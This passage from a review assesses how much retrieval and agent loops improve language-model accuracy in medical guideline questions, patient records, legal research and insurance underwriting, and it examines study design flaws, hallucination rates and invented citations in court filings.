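A German surgical benchmark gives a better estimate of what retrieval adds, because it tested the same models with and without a guideline. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, wrote 50 questions about the German guideline on cancer of the mouth. Their plain RAG system combines keyword and embedding search, reranks the results and gives the model five passages.

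Claude Sonnet 5, used as a judge, compared each answer with the one in the guideline. On average, retrieval cut the share of answers with hallucinated content from 42% to 4% and raised accuracy by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Vollmer and colleagues then repeated the test on 25 more questions.

| Model | Answers with hallucinations, before and after retrieval | Accuracy gain, 50 questions | Accuracy gain, 25 further questions |
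|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% → 4% | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% → 4% | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% → 6% | 0.72 | 1.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% → 2% | 0.36 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5 | 28% → 4% | 0.30 | 0.64 |

On the first 50 questions, the gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5, the two strongest models, could have been due to chance. Vollmer and colleagues conclude that retrieval improves accuracy mostly in weaker models. Results on the further questions only partly support this, since DeepSeek gained as much as the weaker models and even GPT-5 gained significantly. The strong models may have gained little on the first 50 questions because their training already covered those particular answers, or because their scores without retrieval were already close to the maximum.

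The grades may be biased. Three surgeons also graded the answers without being told which ones used the guideline, but when asked to guess, they were right 98.5% of the time. The team therefore relied on the model judge. Its scores closely matched the surgeons', so it could share their bias, as Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge. They did rule out a preference for long answers, because answers with retrieval were shorter (264 words on average, compared with 484) and a gain of 0.48 points remained after adjusting for length.

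The second problem is that the hallucination rate depends heavily on how strictly the graders count. In an earlier round, the surgeons found hallucinations in 1.3% of answers from Mistral without the guideline, while the judge later found them in 36%. Also in the earlier round, a version of GPT-5 with the guideline had a rate of 7.3%, higher than three of the four models without retrieval. Vollmer and colleagues say the two rounds are not directly comparable, although both counted invented details and contradictions of the guideline. In the later round, the surgeons and the judge flagged similar shares of answers overall, so the grading standard seems to have changed between rounds. The fall from 42% to 4% is good evidence that retrieval helps, but a hospital shouldn't expect to measure the same rates.

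The answer key also came from a guideline published in March 2021. A model without that guideline could give sound advice based on newer evidence and lose marks because the advice contradicted the guideline.

Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, found a larger gain with an older, weaker model. They asked 85 questions about two German guidelines on strokes and narrowed neck arteries, and two specialists graded the answers. GPT-4o-mini answered 20.0% correctly without retrieval and 57.6% with plain RAG. The best system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 70.6% correctly, and 10.6% of its answers were wrong rather than merely inaccurate.

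The error analysis is more useful today than the scores, because all four models are old. Retrieval caused 40 of the 50 wrong answers from the systems that used it. Some passages were about the wrong procedure, and some tables were unreadable. Only eight errors came from bad reasoning about the right passage, such as misreading an age threshold for surgery.

Keyword search also did slightly better than the embedding model these systems used, finding the right passage for 82.0% of 384 test questions compared with 74.7%, though the difference could be due to chance. A language model wrote the questions from the passages, so they probably shared more words with the text than a doctor's questions would.

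The German surgical study supports the same conclusion about retrieval. DeepSeek scored 4.96 out of 5 with no hallucinations when the team gave it the correct section of the guideline, and 4.44 when it relied on search. On these questions, better search would have removed most of the remaining errors.

### When a loop helps with patient records

Guideline questions often need only one passage, but a question about a patient may depend on several documents in a history that can run to hundreds. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) compared an agentic system with three kinds of RAG on the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, using questions whose answers experts had agreed on.

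| The agentic system's lead over | 100 questions of medium difficulty | 90 hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple RAG | 5.1 points | 16.2 points |
| Advanced RAG | 1.9 points | 11.2 points |
| RAG with repeated searches | 1.9 points | 9.7 points |

On the medium questions, the leads over the two better kinds of RAG could easily be due to chance. On the hardest questions, all three leads were statistically significant, although the last could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 16.7 points. This is the best medical evidence here for using a loop, because the competing systems could also search.

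A scripted workflow can also produce a good treatment plan, although the evidence is thin. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* (Sarvari, Al-fagih and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow with three fixed steps. GPT-4.1 lists possible diagnoses, the software retrieves four passages for each, and the model writes a plan with references. The team ran 21 cases three times each, and 62 of the 63 plans met every criterion. The remaining plan had only a minor inconsistency in ordering.

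The 21 cases came from the paper's own authors, some of whom developed the product, and the study did not compare the plans with those of another system. Even if the cases were independent and typical of real use, finding no clinical errors in them would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

For calculations, the choice of tool may matter more than retrieval. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes an experiment in which dedicated calculators cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models. The calculators worked better than retrieval alone or letting the model write code. This is another reason to have ordinary software compare a patient's clearance with the threshold.

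### What happens when doctors use these systems

A system that answers test questions well may still not improve a doctor's decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which fifty physicians worked through complex cases. Half of the physicians had GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

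The physicians gained almost nothing from having access to a model that outscored them. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations. The trial also used an old chatbot rather than RAG or an agent.

So far, studies of doctors using agentic systems have mostly measured the doctors' opinions. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026) had 25 physicians and four medical students use an agentic RAG assistant for five working days each in October 2025. The assistant splits up a question, retrieves and verifies sources, and writes an answer with citations. The study measured how valuable the participants found the assistant. They were volunteers, there was no control group, and some of the authors work for the company that makes the assistant. A study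 like this can show whether doctors are willing to use a tool, but not whether it improves their patients' treatment.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) asked physicians to compare an agentic model with non-agentic ones. The physicians found the agentic model's reasoning more trustworthy and were more willing to act on its decisions. One case concerned the use of adenosine, a drug for a racing heart, in a patient with asthma. The model searched the guidelines, found a safety problem its first answer had missed, and corrected the plan.

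A search should catch that kind of error. But the study measured trust and intended use, and the written reasoning that produced this trust may not describe what determined the answer. A better study would include wrong recommendations and count how many the physicians accepted.

In a report cited by Sarvari and colleagues, OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health claim that an assistant based on language models reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. The report covered 39,849 patient visits in Kenya. Error rates are far more relevant to patients than a survey of opinions, but OpenAI has an interest in the result, and the figures don't show how much retrieval contributed, if anything.

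The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends introducing AI systems into practice in stages. One stage is silent testing, in which the system runs on current cases but clinicians do not see its answers. A hospital could test dosing recommendations this way at little risk by recording the system's recommendation for each patient, letting pharmacists decide as usual, and then examining every disagreement.

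### Legal research tools

The Stanford study *Hallucination Free?*, by Magesh and colleagues, found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that use RAG. UNC Law Library cites the study from the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. Demir (2026) notes in *Commit or Abstain?* that the researchers preregistered their method and that vendors had marketed some of the tools as free of hallucinations.

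In the study, hallucinations include more than invented cases. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes the errors as "incorrect or misgrounded" answers. A misgrounded answer cites a source that does not support it, so a tool can hallucinate by this standard even if every case it cites is real.

Demir also gives a hallucination rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models, but that figure comes from a different study, so the gap between 58% and 33% does not measure what retrieval adds. The Stanford rates are best treated as historical because the products have since changed. They still show that connecting a model to a legal database does not by itself make its answers reliable.

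Lawyers report the same problem. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. For example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence might describe a split between the state's courts and cite a case that does not show one. According to Demir, a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

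Newer evaluations are hard to combine. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that they appear slowly, cover particular tools and measure different things. One study asked law professors whether they preferred answers from AI or from other professors, but their preferences are weak evidence of how often the AI is wrong. Vendors make strong claims about new features. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes LexisNexis as promising surveys of all 50 states' laws "in minutes" instead of weeks, but the company publishes few details of how the system works. A buyer usually can't tell whether such a product uses plain RAG, a scripted workflow or an agent loop.

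### When the right case is missing

Demir tested what a model does when none of the available cases supports the lawyer's point, a situation that every legal search tool faces. Each of 5,314 questions gave a model a passage from a court opinion and five candidate summaries of what a cited case had decided, and asked it to pick the right one. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the right summary with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". The test used neither retrieval nor an agent loop.

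The six language models still picked a case in 38% to 86% of those questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did worst. All six ran with little or no reasoning to keep costs low, so a stronger setup would probably do better. The result is still worrying for RAG, because a model faces the same choice whenever the search misses the right passage.

Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly picked a case in 30% of the 1,670 questions that had no right answer. But it also chose "none of these" in 26% of the questions that did have one, while every language model did so in fewer than 8%. Compared with Gemini, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong picks on the first group but more than 660 additional needless abstentions on the second, or at least five for each wrong pick avoided. A lawyer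 would probably accept five extra lookups to keep a bad citation out of a court filing.

The system accepted Gemini's answers only when a decision model agreed, and people reviewed the rest. This halved the number of wrong citations.

### Invented citations in court

Courts provide the best public record of what happens when nobody checks AI output. Damien Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by that date, but it was only a little over half finished, and some rulings probably take time to reach the database.

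Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Demir cites research that makes this less certain. It found that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from 2024. Charlotin and Demir could both be right if the models still invent cases from memory but more people now use them with a search tool. Lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing others sanctioned.

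At the time of Demir's paper, the database listed 2,203 matters. In 933 of them, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support. Checking that a case exists would not catch these errors because, as with the pharmacist's citation to the withdrawn edition, the source is real but the conclusion is wrong.

These counts can't be converted into error rates because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Hicks notes that most cases involve people representing themselves, and *Benchmarking Legal RAG* attributes most of the incidents it counted to consumer chatbots rather than legal research products. The database therefore provides strong evidence that people file material without checking it, but little evidence about how well legal RAG tools work.

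### Underwriting 635 invented applications

Insurance has fewer studies, but one separates easy cases from hard ones unusually clearly. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could decide on applications for small business insurance by accepting them, rejecting them or referring them to a person. Because acceptances and rejections would take effect without an underwriter, this is automated decision-making with an option to refer, rather than decision support.

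The team used a language model to write a 143-page underwriting guide covering 127 types of business, and created five applications for each type. People then checked the applications and the correct answers. In one kind of case, a 12,000-square-foot shop uses half its space for groceries, but the guide allows only grocery areas below 5,000 square feet. The system has to work out that the grocery area is 6,000 square feet and reject the application.

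The "agentic" system is a scripted workflow in which the programmer defined the possible paths and the model's judgement determines which one an application takes. The first step classifies the application as clearly acceptable, clearly unacceptable or uncertain. For uncertain applications, a second step looks for the missing rule or fact, and a third combines facts where necessary. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions with GPT-5.2.

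| Applications (127 of each kind) | Model alone | Plain RAG | Scripted workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every rule | 96.9 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Openly breaks one rule | 84.3 | 83.5 | 81.9 |
| Requires combining several facts | 70.1 | 66.1 | 78.0 |
| Deciding fact missing, but available in outside data | 80.3 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| Deciding fact unobtainable | 56.7 | 53.5 | 84.3 |
| All 635 | 77.6 | 76.9 | 86.5 |

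Plain RAG did no better than the model alone with a fixed extract from the guide in its prompt. The workflow made 61 more correct decisions than plain RAG, mostly by referring applications it could not decide. Of the 61, 39 were among the 127 applications whose deciding fact could not be obtained. The workflow still wrongly accepted or rejected about 20 of those 127 instead of referring them.

The comparison has a serious flaw, because apparently only the workflow could look up outside data, such as property records. The paper's description of the model alone rules out such lookups, and its description of plain RAG does not include them, although one passage on the implementation could mean that all three systems saw the data. If the simpler systems had no access, they could not tell whether a missing fact was available elsewhere or unobtainable. Referring the application would be the careful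 response in either case, but the scoring would often mark a referral as wrong when the fact was available elsewhere.

Plain RAG's score of 85.8% on the recoverable cases is therefore surprising, but the published totals suggest an explanation. Only 127 of the 635 applications should be accepted, the same number that meet every rule, so the right answer in the other four groups was always to reject or refer. A system could score well on the recoverable cases by rejecting them without learning the deciding fact. An insurer that did this would turn away good customers, but the test could not detect the problem because it contained no incomplete applications that deserved acceptance.

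The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the overall score suggests. A separate check for missing facts seems to help a model refer cases it cannot decide, but this may not require three cooperating agents. The simpler two systems also had to report missing facts, but they did so in the same response as their decision. A useful further test would have a single model list the missing facts first, and ordinary software refer the application if the model lists any.

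The extra steps raised the average time from 1.64 seconds for the model alone to 4.72 seconds, which hardly matters for an insurance application. The workflow's explanations were also closer to the reference explanations, with a cosine similarity of 0.779 compared with 0.709. As with embedding search, a wrong number may barely change the similarity score, so the score is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

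### Where the gains recur

The size of a gain depends mostly on what the comparison system was missing.

| Study | System | Compared with | Same information on both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferber and colleagues | Tool loop, then fixed retrieval | Model alone | No |
| Vollmer and colleagues | Plain RAG | Same model without the guideline | No |
| Vach and colleagues | Plain RAG | Same model without the guidelines | No |
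| *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* | Agentic | Three kinds of RAG | All could search the records |
| Richardson and colleagues | Scripted workflow | Model alone; plain RAG | Probably not |

The largest improvements, from 30.3% to 87.2% in oncology and from 20.0% to 57.6% on the stroke guidelines, came from giving a model documents or tools that the comparison system lacked. The ReAct agent in Meta's compliance assistant led on record lookups for the same reason. When both systems could search, as with the myeloma records, the gain was smaller and depended on how difficult the question was.

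None of these results isolates the effect of a ReAct loop. The oncology agent chose its tools freely, but its retrieval followed a script. *ClinAgent* (2026) is explicitly a ReAct agent that searches a clinical trial registry and the medical literature, so such systems do exist in medicine. But there is no comparison that gives a loop and a fixed pipeline the same documents and tools and has clinicians grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them.

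A weaker model often gains more from retrieving the right passage because it contains less knowledge, but it may be unable to run an agent loop. In the oncology study, GPT-4 completed 87.5% of the required tool calls, while Llama-3 70B completed only 39.1% and Mixtral 8x7B only 7.8%. Llama also invented tumour locations and requested pointless calculations. Current open models are much better at calling tools, but an organisation that must run a small model on its own computers should first test whether it can run the loop.

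A scripted workflow can make up for some of that weakness. In the insurance experiment, the workflow raised accuracy by 11.7 percentage points over GPT-4o-mini alone and by 8.9 points over GPT-5.2 alone. With the workflow, GPT-4o-mini made 85.1% of decisions correctly, more than GPT-5.2 did on its own. Part of the gain may come from the outside data, but the result suggests that a well-designed process can improve accuracy more than a better model can.

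### How few studies measure real decisions

*Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies of medical agents published up to December 2025. Most took place in simulations or laboratories, and few were pilots in clinics. The studies mainly measured efficiency and diagnostic accuracy, and rarely safety or patient outcomes. The review excluded plain RAG, so it does not cover the guideline studies above. *CDTD-Agent*, a later multi-agent system for diabetes, reports expert ratings for only one patient case.

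In other regulated fields, the published results for the nuclear licensing agent, CredWise and Ontario Power Generation's system do not measure the quality of real decisions either. In law, the court database records real harm, but only after a judge or an opponent has noticed it, and it does not count the errors that lawyers caught before filing.
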